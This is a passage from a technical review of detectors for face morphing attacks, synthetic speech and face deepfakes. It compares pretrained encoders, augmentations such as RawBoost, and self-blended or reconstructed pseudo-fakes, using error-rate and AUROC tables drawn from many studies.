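| Greedy-DiM (diffusion) | 26.00 | 7.60 |

The random grids and stripes were meant to imitate the traces that generators leave in images, yet they raised the error on four of the six generative sets. They lowered it on six of the eight landmark sets, and on the other two it was already zero. They brought the large gain that their design would predict only on Greedy-DiM. When Ivanovska and colleagues trained on the patterns without blending, the average error was 66%, worse than guessing. The patterns are evidently a poor imitation of the traces most generators leave.

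### Frozen features

Colbois and Marcel used the simplest form of the pretrained approach. They trained a linear classifier on frozen features and tested it on a different family of morphs from those used in training. The landmark, GAN and diffusion morphs all came from the same pairs of people, so a change of camera or population couldn't affect the result.

Pretraining helped most clearly when the portraits varied. On varied portraits from the photo site Flickr, a classifier on CLIP features had errors of 0.9% to 8.3% on unseen morph families, while MixFaceNet, a convolutional network trained directly on the images, had errors of 18.1% to 34.6%. The CLIP classifier's error was lowest on GAN morphs, at about 1% whether it was trained on landmark or diffusion morphs. On FRGC, a collection of uniform, passport-like portraits, MixFaceNet did better in four of the six combinations of training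 and test families, and neither detector's error exceeded 5.3%.

They also tried training on genuine faces alone. A *Gaussian mixture* describes the genuine feature vectors as a set of overlapping clusters:

$$p(h)=\sum_{k}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the weight of cluster $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its spread. The detector flags a photograph if its feature vector $h$ has a low density. The best features on FRGC came from DNADet, a network pretrained to recognise blur, compression and other degradations, and kept the error below 1% on every family. On the Flickr portraits, the same method had errors of 27% to 33%, presumably because genuine pictures that vary so much don't form tight clusters. The method also uses some attack data, since Colbois and Marcel chose the number of clusters using morphs.

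### Adapting CLIP, or only its prompts

*MADation* (Caldeira, Ozgur and colleagues, 2025) adapted CLIP with LoRA, training it on SMDD's 25,000 synthetic faces and 15,000 OpenCV morphs of such faces. Over six sets of morphs, the average EER was 11.9% for both a smaller and a larger CLIP encoder, compared with 21.5% and 20.0% respectively with frozen features. The same two architectures trained from random weights had EERs of 22.1% and 28.9%, so pretraining without adaptation hardly helped the smaller one. *R-FLoRA*, a 2026 detector, adjusts the effect of LoRA for each photograph according to its fine detail.

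CLIP can also detect some morphs without any training on them. In *MADPromptS*, Caldeira, Boutros and Damer (2025) compared each portrait with phrases for "morph" and "genuine". The larger CLIP had an average error of 29.9% in the MADation study. Scaling the pixel values as in CLIP's own training reduced this to 15.8%, and adding a full stop to each phrase reduced it to 14.3%. Averaging 40 phrases per class, such as "smiling face image morphing attack.", lowered it to 11.6%. That last figure may be slightly too low, because they compared several sets of phrases on the test data.

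This untrained detector had errors of 4.5% and 3.6% on two sets of MIPGAN morphs, but 12.9% on FaceMorpher and 23.6% on WebMorph, both landmark tools. MADation's larger encoder did better on FaceMorpher, with an error of 0.4%, but worse on the MIPGAN sets, with 20.3% and 9.1%. MADation's pixel scaling, rather than its training on landmark morphs, could explain much of this gap on MIPGAN, because untrained CLIP with the same scaling already had errors of 18.9% and 12.8%.

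### Multimodal language models

Marić, Ivanovska and Štruc (2026), in *Exploring Multimodal Large Language Models for Morphing Attack Detection*, tested four openly available models that accept both pictures and text. They asked each model for six separate assessments, including skin texture, lighting and the edges of the face, each scored from 0 to 10,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models had kept returning the same few numbers.

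Google's Gemma-3 did best, with an average error of 32.1%. It did well on some morphs (6.2% on Greedy-DiM) but failed on others (57.1% on StyleGAN2 morphs of FRGC portraits). Marić and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Gemma-3 with LoRA on SMDD faces and pseudo-fakes much like SelfMAD's. Its average error was 15.0%, compared with 27.5% for a classifier on the same model's frozen features. The adapted model returns only a score, without the written assessments.

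### Which morphs each detector misses

The next table compares the EERs, in per cent, of SelfMAD, MADation and the adapted Gemma-3. Every test uses the same 204 genuine portraits from the FRLL collection, so each portrait wrongly flagged as a morph adds about half a percentage point to the false alarm rate. A dash means there is no published result.

| Test morphs | SelfMAD | MADation, smaller CLIP | MADation, larger CLIP | Adapted Gemma-3 |
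|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark: AMSL | 1.0 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.7 |
| Landmark: FaceMorpher | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Landmark: OpenCV | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Landmark: WebMorph | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| GAN: StyleGAN2 | 10.3 | 17.2 | 25.0 | 6.8 |
| GAN: MIPGAN-II | – | 22.2 | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| Diffusion: Greedy-DiM | 7.6 | – | – | 11.8 |
| Diffusion: MorDIFF | – | 1.1 | 19.3 or 20.4 | 17.3 |

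The MADation paper gives two values for the larger encoder on MorDIFF. The table has no diffusion set with results for both SelfMAD and MADation, so it can't be used to rank them on diffusion morphs. All the detectors used SMDD's synthetic faces as genuine samples, but only MADation trained on finished morphs. Those morphs were made with OpenCV, so the OpenCV row doesn't test MADation on an unseen attack.

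SelfMAD's simulation produces the same kind of double outline as landmark morphs, which may explain its low errors on them. But Gemma-3 trained on nearly the same pseudo-fakes and still had a 12.7% error on AMSL. Marić and colleagues compared the two on 12 sets, where SelfMAD's error averaged 5.7% and Gemma-3's 9.9%. SelfMAD's network is far smaller and started from ImageNet weights, so Gemma-3's broader pretraining wasn't enough to match it. Marić and colleagues suggest that SelfMAD's convolutional network is better at finding small local flaws.

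MADation was trained only on landmark morphs, so its high error rates on GAN morphs are unsurprising. But its smaller encoder had a 1.1% error rate on MorDIFF, which shows that landmark training can sometimes transfer to morphs made by a diffusion model.

StyleGAN2 morphs may also be difficult because StyleGAN2 generated SMDD's genuine faces, so the training data labels that generator's traces as genuine. This could have a similar effect to labelling blended faces "real", which weakened deepfake detectors on other datasets. None of these studies tested this explanation, and there is evidence against a simple version of it. IDistill, an older detector that uses identity information, was also trained on SMDD, yet its error on the same StyleGAN2 morphs was only 2.0%.

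### After printing and scanning

Colbois and Marcel trained classifiers on digital FRGC files, then printed portraits at passport size, scanned them and tested the classifiers on the scans. On digital files, no error rate exceeded 0.2%. The table gives the EER in per cent on the scans. The training data included the other two types of morph in the table but not MIPGAN.

| Detector | Landmark | MIPGAN | Diffusion |
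|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 4.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| AIM features | 4.8 | 32.5 | 30.1 |
| DINOv2 features | 8.9 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| DNADet features | 16.2 | 60.5 | 56.6 |
| MixFaceNet | 22.1 | 50.2 | 32.3 |

AIM is an encoder pretrained to predict each patch of an image from the patches before it. After printing and scanning, generated morphs became harder to detect than landmark morphs for every detector except the one on DINOv2 features. This fits Colbois and Marcel's suspicion that printing and scanning degrade a generator's traces, while the double outlines in landmark morphs are coarse enough to survive. DINOv2's features must respond to something in generated morphs that also survives, though the test used only one machine for printing and scanning. *Empowering Morphing Attack Detection using Interpretable Image-Text Foundation Model*, a 2025 study of five morphing methods, also found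 that the effect of the medium depends on how the morph was made.

Self-morphing didn't solve the problem of printed and scanned morphs either. At the threshold that rejected 1% of genuine photographs, the detector by Kashiani and colleagues missed no digital MIPGAN morphs but 68% of the printed and scanned ones. The ordinary network missed 96% of the printed and scanned morphs. In another dataset, printing and scanning also raised the adapted Gemma-3's error on landmark morphs from 18.9% to 28.3%.

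## Synthetic speech: altered recordings against self-supervised speech models

Telephone networks and messaging apps compress speech, which can hide the traces a synthesiser leaves, much as printing and scanning can hide the traces of a morph. Many speech detectors also train on one unusually clean dataset, ASVspoof 2019, whose genuine speech comes from about 100 people recorded in an anechoic chamber. Pascu, Stan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards generalisable and calibrated audio deepfake detection with self-supervised representations* that the length of silences and the bitrate in this dataset correlate with the label, so a network can use either as a shortcut.

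Detectors can make far more errors on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and faked celebrity voices from the internet. Dao, Evans and Matrouf (2024), in *Spoofing detection in the wild*, cite an earlier test in which a detector called RawGAT-ST had an EER of 1.2% on the test part of ASVspoof 2019 and 37.1% on In-the-Wild.

### Noise, codecs and RawBoost

Developers usually try to close this gap by degrading the training recordings. Dao and colleagues add echoes measured in real rooms, background music, noise, or three to eight other voices. They also use SpecAugment, which blanks out short stretches of time and narrow bands of frequency. In *Unmasking Deepfakes*, Rimon, Gal and Permuter (2025) compress recordings as MP3 or M4A files, remove high frequencies, and mask patches of various shapes. These changes are all nuisance augmentations because they leave the label the same.

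Tak, Kamble and colleagues (2021), in *RawBoost*, designed a set of distortions for telephone speech that needs no library of noises or echoes. It has three parts:

1. *Filtering and harmonics.* The program weakens five random frequency bands and adds overtones, as overloaded equipment does. A 200 Hz tone gains fainter companions at 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 Hz.
2. *Impulses.* It changes up to 10% of the samples in the waveform, replacing a value $x$ with $x(1+2d)$, where $d$ is a random number between −1 and 1. A sample of 0.2 becomes 0.4 if $d$ is 0.5, and zero if $d$ is −0.5.
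3. *Background noise.* It adds filtered white noise 10 to 40 decibels quieter than the speech. At 20 decibels, the noise has a tenth of the speech's amplitude.

Tak and colleagues tested RawBoost on RawNet2, a network that reads the waveform directly. They trained the network on ASVspoof 2019 and tested it on ASVspoof 2021, where most recordings had passed through telephone networks or internet calls.

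| Distortion in training | EER (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 9.50 |
| Filtering and harmonics | 7.22 |
| Impulses | 6.09 |
| Background noise | 7.85 |
| Filtering and harmonics, then impulses | 5.31 |
| All three | 5.39 |

Some distortions do harm. The additive noise from another toolkit, WavAugment, raised the error to 13.38%.

The fake voices in this test came from the same algorithms as in the 2019 challenge, but the transmission was new. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (Tak, Todisco and colleagues, 2022) later reported errors separately for each kind of transmission. It used AASIST, a detector that treats moments in time and bands of frequency as points in a graph and learns how they relate. RawBoost cut AASIST's error on calls over the traditional telephone network from 16.7% to 6.9%, but raised it from 2.4% to 3.8% on recordings that hadn't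 been transmitted.

Both sets of recordings contained 13 attacks that were not among the six used in training. If RawBoost had helped the network detect new synthesisers, the error on untransmitted speech should have fallen too. It rose slightly, but this may be chance, because the figures come from the best of three runs and the runs varied a lot.

Speech researchers can simulate attacks with *copy synthesis*. A program reduces a genuine recording to acoustic features, and a vocoder (the part of a synthesiser that produces the waveform) rebuilds the sound from them. The words and the speaker stay the same, so a detector has to rely on the vocoder's traces. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) lists copy synthesis as one training stage of a baseline system, but it is far less common than adding noise or applying codecs.

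### How speech models learn without labels

Pretrained speech encoders learn from recordings alone, without transcripts or examples of fakes. In wav2vec 2.0, a convolutional network first turns the waveform into one vector for every 20 milliseconds. Pretraining hides some of these vectors, and a transformer uses the rest to compute an output $c$ for each hidden position. The model then has to pick the correct vector $q$, in a simplified (quantised) form, from a line-up that also contains vectors from other hidden positions. Its loss is

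$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{\,s(c,q)/\kappa}}{\sum_{q'}e^{\,s(c,q')/\kappa}},$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity, $\kappa$ is a constant, and the sum covers the whole line-up. With 100 wrong candidates and no idea which vector is right, the loss is $\ln 101\approx4.6$. To lower it, the model has to learn how natural speech continues from one moment to the next.

XLS-R is a family of wav2vec 2.0 models with 300 million, one billion or two billion parameters, pretrained on about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. Like XLS-R, WavLM is trained to predict hidden parts of a recording, but some of its input has added noise, so its pretraining includes a kind of nuisance augmentation.

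A developer can train a linear probe on such an encoder's vectors, averaged over time, or fine-tune the encoder together with a larger classifier. Tak and colleagues used fine-tuning in 2022, replacing AASIST's first layer with the smallest XLS-R. Without RawBoost, this lowered the error on untransmitted speech from 2.4% to 0.3%. Adding RawBoost didn't change that figure, but it cut the error on telephone calls from 7.8% to 0.6%. The encoder reduced errors on new attacks, while RawBoost helped mostly on degraded lines.

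Even with the encoder, the added distortion had to resemble the distortion in the test audio to help much. On a second part of ASVspoof 2021, which contains compressed audio and more than 100 attack algorithms, the XLS-R detector had an average error rate of 7.7% without RawBoost. RawBoost's settings for telephone speech lowered this only to 7.3%. Adding background noise, which resembles the effect of compression more closely, lowered it to 3.7%. Tak and colleagues chose that setting because it worked best on this database, so the 3.7% may be slightly optimistic.

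### In-the-Wild, from 2024 to 2026

Dao and colleagues tested three remedies on In-the-Wild after training on 13 attacks from ASVspoof 2019. The first was the mixture of echoes, voices, music, noise and masking. The second was to pretrain a ResNet to tell apart 6,112 speakers in VoxCeleb2, a collection of more than a million genuine recordings, and then fine-tune it to detect fakes. Unlike wav2vec 2.0's pretraining, this pretraining used speaker labels.

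The third remedy was a *Siamese* model, which passes the suspect recording and a known genuine one through the same network and measures how similar they are. In training, the genuine recording came either from the same speaker or from any speaker. The table gives the EER in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Detector | No augmentation | Augmentation | Augmentation and pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
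| ResNet | 37.90 | 22.42 | 12.76 |
| AASIST | 46.07 | 33.60 | – |
| RawGAT-ST | 43.03 | 29.53 | – |
| Siamese, same speaker | – | 20.90 | 14.78 |
| Siamese, any speaker | – | 18.50 | 12.44 |

Augmentation lowered the ResNet's error by 15 points, and pretraining lowered it by another 10. The Siamese design reduced error by four points without pretraining but by almost nothing with it. No run used pretraining without augmentation, so the experiment can't show which of the two helps more. The pretraining data, VoxCeleb2, consists of celebrities' voices from online videos, much like the genuine recordings in In-the-Wild, so pretraining may have helped mainly by exposing the model to similar recordings.

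Pascu and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They trained a linear probe with fewer than 2,000 parameters on the frozen features of the largest XLS-R model, using only ASVspoof 2019 data, and compared it with RawNet2. The table gives the EER in per cent.

| Test data | RawNet2 | Frozen XLS-R |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019, test part | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| In-the-Wild | 46.7 | 7.2 |
| TIMIT-TTS | 2.4 | 11.5 |
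| TIMIT-TTS, processed | 27.9 | 3.6 |
| Fake-or-Real | 52.1 | 6.9 |
| PartialSpoof (only parts of a clip are fake) | 33.1 | 5.1 |
| ODSS (three languages) | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| MLAAD (23 languages) | 34.4 | 20.0 |
| Mean | 30.9 | 8.8 |

The mean includes the test part of the training dataset. Without it, the difference is still very large, with errors of 34.5% and 10.0%. RawNet2 did better only on the original TIMIT-TTS files, and compression, pitch shifts and similar processing eliminated its advantage there.

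Detection error depended heavily on the encoder. Pascu and colleagues compared 11 encoders on four of these datasets. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models of the same size, pretrained on similar amounts of speech. The probe on the model pretrained on 53,000 hours of English averaged 42.9% error, while the probe on the model pretrained on 56,000 hours in many languages averaged 11.6%. A third model of that size, pretrained on 436,000 hours in many languages, averaged 16.2%, so variety seems to help more than quantity. The largest XLS-R averaged 6.5%.

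These results are a few years old, but newer systems trained on the same labelled data have hardly improved on them. Das, El Kheir and colleagues (2026), in *Can SSL Frontend Generalize to All-Type Audio Spoofing?*, fine-tuned the smallest XLS-R on ASVspoof 2019 and got an error rate of 9.77% on In-the-Wild, slightly worse than Pascu and colleagues' frozen but much larger model. Adding fake music, singing and environmental sounds to the training data lowered this to 3.47%. On the compressed part of ASVspoof 2021, Tak and colleagues' best run reached 2.85% in 2022, and Rimon and colleagues reached 2.92% in 2025, both after training on ASVspoof 2019.

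More labelled speech doesn't guarantee the same gain. In *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Ali, Subramani and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a WavLM detector on about 200,000 clips in nine languages, including fakes from more than 70 synthesisers. They got 8.42% on In-the-Wild.

### One synthesiser, trained again

A synthesiser can also change when it is retrained. In *Spoofing attack augmentation*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained VITS, a text-to-speech system, four times. The second version represented the sound's frequencies more coarsely than the first, the third was trained on different recordings, and the fourth differed only in its random starting weights. By the usual definition, none of these versions is an unseen attack for a detector trained on labelled fakes from another, because both are VITS.

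The next table shows the EER (%) of three detectors trained on fakes from the first version. All three had an EER of 0% on that version.

| Change to VITS | RawNet2 | AASIST | AASIST with XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarser frequencies | 6.27 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Different training recordings | 8.50 | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Different random start | 7.93 | 1.20 | 0.00 |

RawNet2's error reached 18% in the worst pairing of versions, so it had evidently learned something peculiar to one set of VITS weights. Neither of the other detectors exceeded 3% in any test. AASIST alone did nearly as well as the version with XLS-R, so a pretrained encoder wasn't necessary here. The genuine recordings stayed the same throughout, so a change of microphone or speaker can't explain the differences. If the detectors had also trained on those recordings, all the measured errors would be lower than the errors in actual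 use.

Ge and colleagues then trained the detectors on fakes from the last three versions together and tested them on the first. RawNet2's error was 2.2%, compared with 6% to 13% after training on any one of the three versions, and the other two detectors made no errors. Ge and colleagues call this *spoofing attack augmentation*. Unlike noise and codecs, it varies the attack itself, but the developer needs a working copy of the synthesiser. They didn't test whether it helps against a different algorithm.

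Detecting attacks that were absent from training is a harder problem, and some kinds are harder to detect than others. *Audio Language Model for Deepfake Detection Grounded in Acoustic Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports training on six attacks from ASVspoof 2019 and testing on the other 13. Several attacks that convert one person's recorded speech into another's voice caused the largest drops in performance.

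### ASVspoof 5

The fifth ASVspoof challenge, held in 2024, used different attacks in each dataset: eight for training, eight for development and 16 for the final test. The test also applied 11 kinds of compression to both genuine and fake speech, and some fakes used adversarial filters. The organisers trimmed the silence at the start and end of each clip, which removed a shortcut available to detectors in the past.

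Entrants in the open category could use pretrained models only if the pretraining data didn't overlap with the test data. This excluded XLS-R, which had been pretrained on the audiobook collection that supplied the challenge's genuine speech. In *WavLM model ensemble for audio deepfake detection*, Combei, Stan and colleagues (2024) report that, on part of the development data, a linear probe on the largest XLS-R had an error of 0.96%, while one on the base WavLM, which the rules allowed, had 9.93%. That XLS-R model is about 20 times larger, but some of its lead may also come from earlier exposure to the genuine recordings, which can give an encoder an unfair advantage even if it has never processed a fake.

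Combei and colleagues entered a combination of four WavLM models, three of them fine-tuned. Its error rose from 0.72% on the development data to 17.08% in the final test. New attacks can't be the whole explanation for the increase, since the development attacks were also absent from the challenge's training data. The final test also introduced compression and adversarial filters.

Their augmentation may have made detection worse. They added noise and echo to half of the genuine recordings from the challenge and to none of the fakes, so a network could learn that a noisy recording is probably genuine. They did not test the effect of this augmentation separately.

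Rimon and colleagues later did much better on the same test without outside data. Pretraining wav2vec 2.0 on the challenge's own recordings lowered the error from 40.6% to 26.4%, so self-supervised learning can evidently help without a web-scale collection. Their full system, with masking, RawBoost, low-pass filtering and compression, had an error of 4.08%. The paper also reports test errors for alternative designs, so knowing those results may have helped them choose the final system.

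### Processed and laundered speech in SAFE

*Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 competition whose organisers released no data. Teams submitted programs that ran on a closed server. The test contained speech from 13 synthesisers and 21 genuine sources, ranging from podcasts to Japanese shortwave radio.

The challenge had three tasks. In the first, the fakes were unaltered. In the second, the organisers compressed, resampled or otherwise processed the fakes. In the third, they "laundered" the fakes by adding car noise or echo, or by playing them through a loudspeaker into a microphone. The genuine recordings stayed the same throughout. The score is balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine recordings accepted, so random guessing would score about 50%.

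| Detector | Unaltered | Processed | Laundered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team (Politecnico di Milano) | 87 | 80 | 66 |
| WavLM with RawBoost (Ali and colleagues) | 81 | 82 | 50 |
| MAE-AST with RawBoost (Ali and colleagues) | 64 | 54 | 62 |

MAE-AST is an encoder pretrained to fill in masked parts of a spectrogram. The organisers list Ali and colleagues' team at 75% on the first task. The 81% figure may be for the smaller public part of the data. The best team caught 79% of the unaltered fakes but only 39% of the laundered ones.

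WavLM scored between 73% and 85% on every kind of processing except added noise, where it scored 52%. Ali and colleagues had used RawBoost's filtering and impulses but left out its steady background noise, the kind the organisers added. The noise in WavLM's pretraining evidently didn't make up for the omission. Object recognition networks failed in a similar way on the one type of noise missing from their training. WavLM also scored at chance (51%) on car noise. Larger training sets did not help with laundered speech.

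Neural codecs, which compress sound with one neural network and rebuild it with another, instead raised the score of the best team's detector, from 87% on unaltered fakes to 92% with one codec and 95% with another. Trapeznikov and colleagues suggest that this is because the codecs' decoders resemble those in synthesisers. If so, a genuine call sent through a neural codec might set off a false alarm, like a photograph rebuilt by an autoencoder, but SAFE couldn't measure this because it processed only the fakes.

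The final scores also overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because teams could submit up to five times a day and received scores for each anonymised source in the public part. An operator who faces a new synthesiser gets no such feedback. The winner's first submission scored 52%, and no team's first attempt reached 65%, although some early entries were probably trial runs.

### Music, singing and other sounds

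Das and colleagues tested how well speech pretraining works for other kinds of audio. They compared XLS-R with EAT, an encoder pretrained on AudioSet, a broad collection of everyday sounds. They fully fine-tuned both encoders, first on fake speech alone and then on four kinds of fake audio together. The table gives the EER in per cent.

| Encoder | Fakes in training | Speech | Music | Environmental sound | Singing |
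|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | Speech | 0.43 | 47.56 | 48.80 | 31.73 |
| EAT | Speech | 1.10 | 49.97 | 29.72 | 46.79 |
| XLS-R | All four | 0.78 | 18.73 | 43.60 | 8.33 |
| EAT | All four | 1.14 | 0.17 | 2.80 | 12.26 |
| XLS-R and EAT | All four | 0.74 | 0.02 | 3.32 | 8.16 |

When the labelled data contained only speech, both encoders performed close to chance on music. More surprisingly, XLS-R had an error of 43.6% on environmental sound even after training on labelled examples of it, while EAT had an error of 2.8% with the same examples. XLS-R's features apparently lacked the information the classifier needed. Das and colleagues attribute this to pretraining on speech alone, but the encoders also differ in their input, since XLS-R reads the waveform and EAT reads a spectrogram.

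The last row is for the two encoders joined together, with 18 of the 24 layers kept in each. This pair had the lowest average error, 3.0%, over six test sets, including In-the-Wild. The best single encoder pretrained on both speech and other sounds averaged 6.0%.

Some results are hard to explain by what an encoder has learned about sound. EAT had an error of 12.7% on In-the-Wild after training only on fake music, compared with 20.8% after training on fake speech. Fake music has no obvious advantage over fake speech as training data for detecting cloned celebrity voices, so the detector may be responding partly to how each dataset's makers processed their files.

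Real recordings often mix several kinds of sound, and a forger can fake the voice, the background or both. On a dataset of such mixtures, XLS-R trained on all four kinds of fake had an error of 33.4%. EAT alone had 13.0%, and adding XLS-R to it raised the error to 15.1%.

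## Changing the training data or the model while holding the other fixed

New detectors usually change the encoder, training data and training recipe together, so a higher score can't be attributed to any one of them. On Celeb-DF-v2, the 2022 self-blending detector scored 93.2% in its own paper, and the CLIP version of GenD later scored 96.0%. Shiohara and Yamasaki built the self-blending detector with an EfficientNet-b4 pretrained on ImageNet, self-blended images, eight frames per video and an optimiser that favours weights that can change slightly with little increase in loss. Yermakov and colleagues changed all of these for GenD and also trained far fewer weights, and any of these changes could explain the 2.8-point difference.

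The recipe alone can outweigh the encoder. In GenD, tuning the normalisation layers mattered far more than the choice among its three encoders.

A few papers include a proper control. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) compares its detector with a plain version that has the same pretrained weights, training videos, classifier and optimiser. The full detector also trains on copies of those videos with altered frequency content and uses two extra losses. These additions raised the average AUROC on other datasets by 15.2 points. Pretraining can't explain that gain, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the losses.

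*Generalized Deepfakes Detection with Reconstructed-Blended Images and Multi-scale Feature Reconstruction Network* (2023) changed the training data and the network separately. EfficientNet-b4 averaged 96.96% when trained on the paper's new pseudo-fakes and 96.79% when trained on self-blended images, so the new data alone added almost nothing.

*Energy-Based Constraint Networks* (2026) compares two kinds of training data using the same frozen DINOv2 encoder. Training on artificially corrupted faces gave 69.8% on Celeb-DF, while training on real deepfakes paired with their originals gave 82.0%, so simulated attacks don't always beat real ones. Using both gave 87.0%, but that version also had extra network branches, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone.

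### The encoder, with self-blended images held fixed

Results in the May 2026 paper on the Alpha Blending Hypothesis allow a rough estimate of the encoder's effect. Yermakov and colleagues tested the original self-blending detector and, elsewhere in the paper, a Perception Encoder they trained on self-blended images from the same FaceForensics++ videos. The two sets of results share 14 test datasets. The table's last column shows BlenD, which uses the same encoder and the same kind of pseudo-fake but real images from 50 sources. All scores are AUROC in per cent.

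| Test dataset | EfficientNet-b4, FaceForensics++ | Perception Encoder, FaceForensics++ | Perception Encoder, 50 sources (BlenD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UADFV | 98.2 | 97.3 | 99.2 |
| DFD | 87.8 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| DFDC | 73.6 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| FaceShifter | 78.4 | 93.3 | 94.3 |
| Celeb-DF-v2 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 90.0 |
| KoDF | 88.0 | 84.3 | 94.7 |
| FakeAVCeleb | 98.7 | 93.2 | 99.0 |
| DFDM | 99.7 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
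| PolyGlotFake | 75.6 | 82.0 | 95.5 |
| IDForge | 98.4 | 96.4 | 99.0 |
| FFIW | 88.1 | 93.2 | 96.5 |
| DeepSpeak v1.1 | 63.3 | 74.2 | 89.3 |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 59.6 | 70.0 | 75.6 |
| Celeb-DF++ | 59.9 | 77.8 | 79.4 |
| Mean | 82.5 | 87.6 | 92.2 |

The first two columns add up to 1,155.5 and 1,226.4, so the estimated effect of the encoder is

$$\frac{1226.4}{14}-\frac{1155.5}{14}=87.6-82.5=5.1\text{ points}.$$

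The larger encoder did better on nine datasets and worse on five.

This estimate may be too high, because the training recipes also differ. Shiohara and Yamasaki chose the final version of their network using only real videos and self-blended copies. Yermakov and colleagues describe choosing the final version with validation videos that include forgeries, taken from FFIW, both DeepSpeak datasets and Celeb-DF++. The Perception Encoder gained an average of 11.1 points on those four datasets and 2.7 on the other ten. Three of the four are also the hardest in the table, so a better encoder might have gained more there even without those validation videos.

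The method of cropping faces matters too. The original detector scored 86.2% on Celeb-DF-v2 here, seven points below its published result.

Much smaller networks can also differ by about five points. Shiohara and Yamasaki trained five such networks on self-blended images, and their averages over four datasets ranged from 86.3% for Xception to 91.0% for EfficientNet-b4. One of the four datasets was the FaceForensics++ test set, where every network scored at least 97.8%.

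### Real images and labelled fakes, with the encoder held fixed

Moving from FaceForensics++ videos to BlenD's real images raised the average by another 4.6 points, about as much as changing the encoder did. BlenD trains on 25,000 real faces from ScaleDF, a collection of 5.8 million real images and 8.8 million fakes, but uses none of the fakes. Instead, it pairs each real face with one self-blended counterpart. The version trained on FaceForensics++ used one frame per video, so the move increased both the number of images and their variety. Experiments by Yermakov and colleagues suggest that adding more images soon stops helping on its own, since scores levelled off at around 5,000 real images.

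Across 15 datasets (the 14 above plus RedFace), BlenD averaged 91.3%, GenD with the Perception Encoder 90.4%, and the original self-blending detector 81.2%.

The choice of labelled fakes can matter more than either change. When Yermakov and colleagues trained the Perception Encoder on Celeb-DF++, it averaged 74.5% on other datasets. Replacing the dataset's fakes with self-blended copies of its real videos raised the average to 89.6%. The same replacement raised it from 81.5% to 91.7% with FFIW and from 82.0% to 90.7% with DeepSpeak v1.1. FaceForensics++ was the only one of five datasets whose own fakes did as well as self-blended images.

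Those fakes have another advantage besides their seams, because FaceForensics++ also includes the real video each one was made from. Yermakov and colleagues tested whether this matters by drawing 40 training sets from the dataset, all with the same real videos and the same number of fakes. In half of the sets, every fake shared its background with one of the real videos, and in the other half none did. Training on the sets with shared backgrounds gave better validation scores on other datasets and slowed overfitting, presumably because the network couldn't use the background as a shortcut.

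### TwinD's two pseudo-fakes

TwinD, released in November 2026, gives the clearest evidence on the effect of training data. Yermakov and colleagues kept the Perception Encoder and a LoRA recipe fixed while changing the fakes in the training data. They call their pseudo-fakes *twins* because each is made from a real frame and used alongside it in training. Both members of a pair get the same random compression, blur and other nuisance augmentations.

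Blob twins, the self-blended images with a round mask, imitate blending and need no generator. The mask's value at distance $d$ from the centre is

$$M=2^{-(d/\rho)^8},$$

where $\rho$ is the radius of the blob. It falls from 0.89 at 80% of the radius to 0.5 at the edge and 0.05 at 120%. The blob covers between 8% and 50% of the face crop, and the program blends it in at either full strength or 30%.

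A *reconstruction twin* imitates the last step of many recent generators, in which a decoder produces the pixels. The program takes a real frame $I$ and passes it through the autoencoder of CogVideoX, a video generator. The output $I'$ shows the same scene but carries the decoder's traces. The program then puts some of the real pixels back:

$$\hat I=M I+(1-M)I'.$$

Here $M$ is 1 where the real pixels are restored and 0 elsewhere. The restored area is a random share of the frame, from 0 to 90%, and consists of either small squares or irregular patches. The detector therefore has to recognise decoder traces even when they cover only part of a face. Removing this step lowered the average on entire face synthesis by 2.7 points.

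A third of TwinD's training pairs contain a blob twin, a third contain a reconstruction twin, and a third contain a FaceForensics++ forgery. There are only 7,652 real frames, three quarters from FaceForensics++ and the rest from Casual Conversations v2, a video collection with many different people, cameras and lighting conditions.

The benchmark has 19 datasets, none of which overlaps with the training data. TwinD scored highest on 17 of them. Its average was 96.3%, compared with 87.4% for GenD, the best of 15 earlier detectors. On the five datasets of entire face synthesis, TwinD averaged 95.6% and GenD 78.1%.

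### What each kind of fake contributes

The next table gives the mean AUROC, in per cent, of TwinD models trained on different fakes. Each figure averages three training runs, and every run used the same number of pairs. Four of the 19 datasets contain both kinds of fake and are included only in the last column.

| Fakes in training | Ten blending datasets | Five datasets of entire face synthesis | All 19 |
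|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ only | 96.6 | 70.9 | 85.7 |
| Blob twins only | 97.2 | 73.4 | 86.8 |
| Reconstruction twins only | 64.9 | 91.4 | 75.7 |
| Both twins | 96.1 | 94.6 | 94.3 |
| FaceForensics++ and blob twins | 98.3 | 77.2 | 89.4 |
| FaceForensics++ and reconstruction twins | 92.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| All three | 97.9 | 95.3 | 96.1 |

Each type of twin mainly helps the detector catch its own kind of fake, as in the invented example of a detector with two cues. Removing reconstruction twins from the full set lowered the score on entire face synthesis by 18.1 points and didn't change the score on blending fakes. Training on reconstruction twins alone lowered the score on blending fakes by 33.0 points. Every row used the same Perception Encoder, so even a strong pretrained encoder didn't make up for a cue missing from the labelled data.

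Without the DFDM dataset, the 33-point loss on blending fakes would be about 25 points. The detector trained only on reconstruction twins scored 0.2% on DFDM, far below chance.

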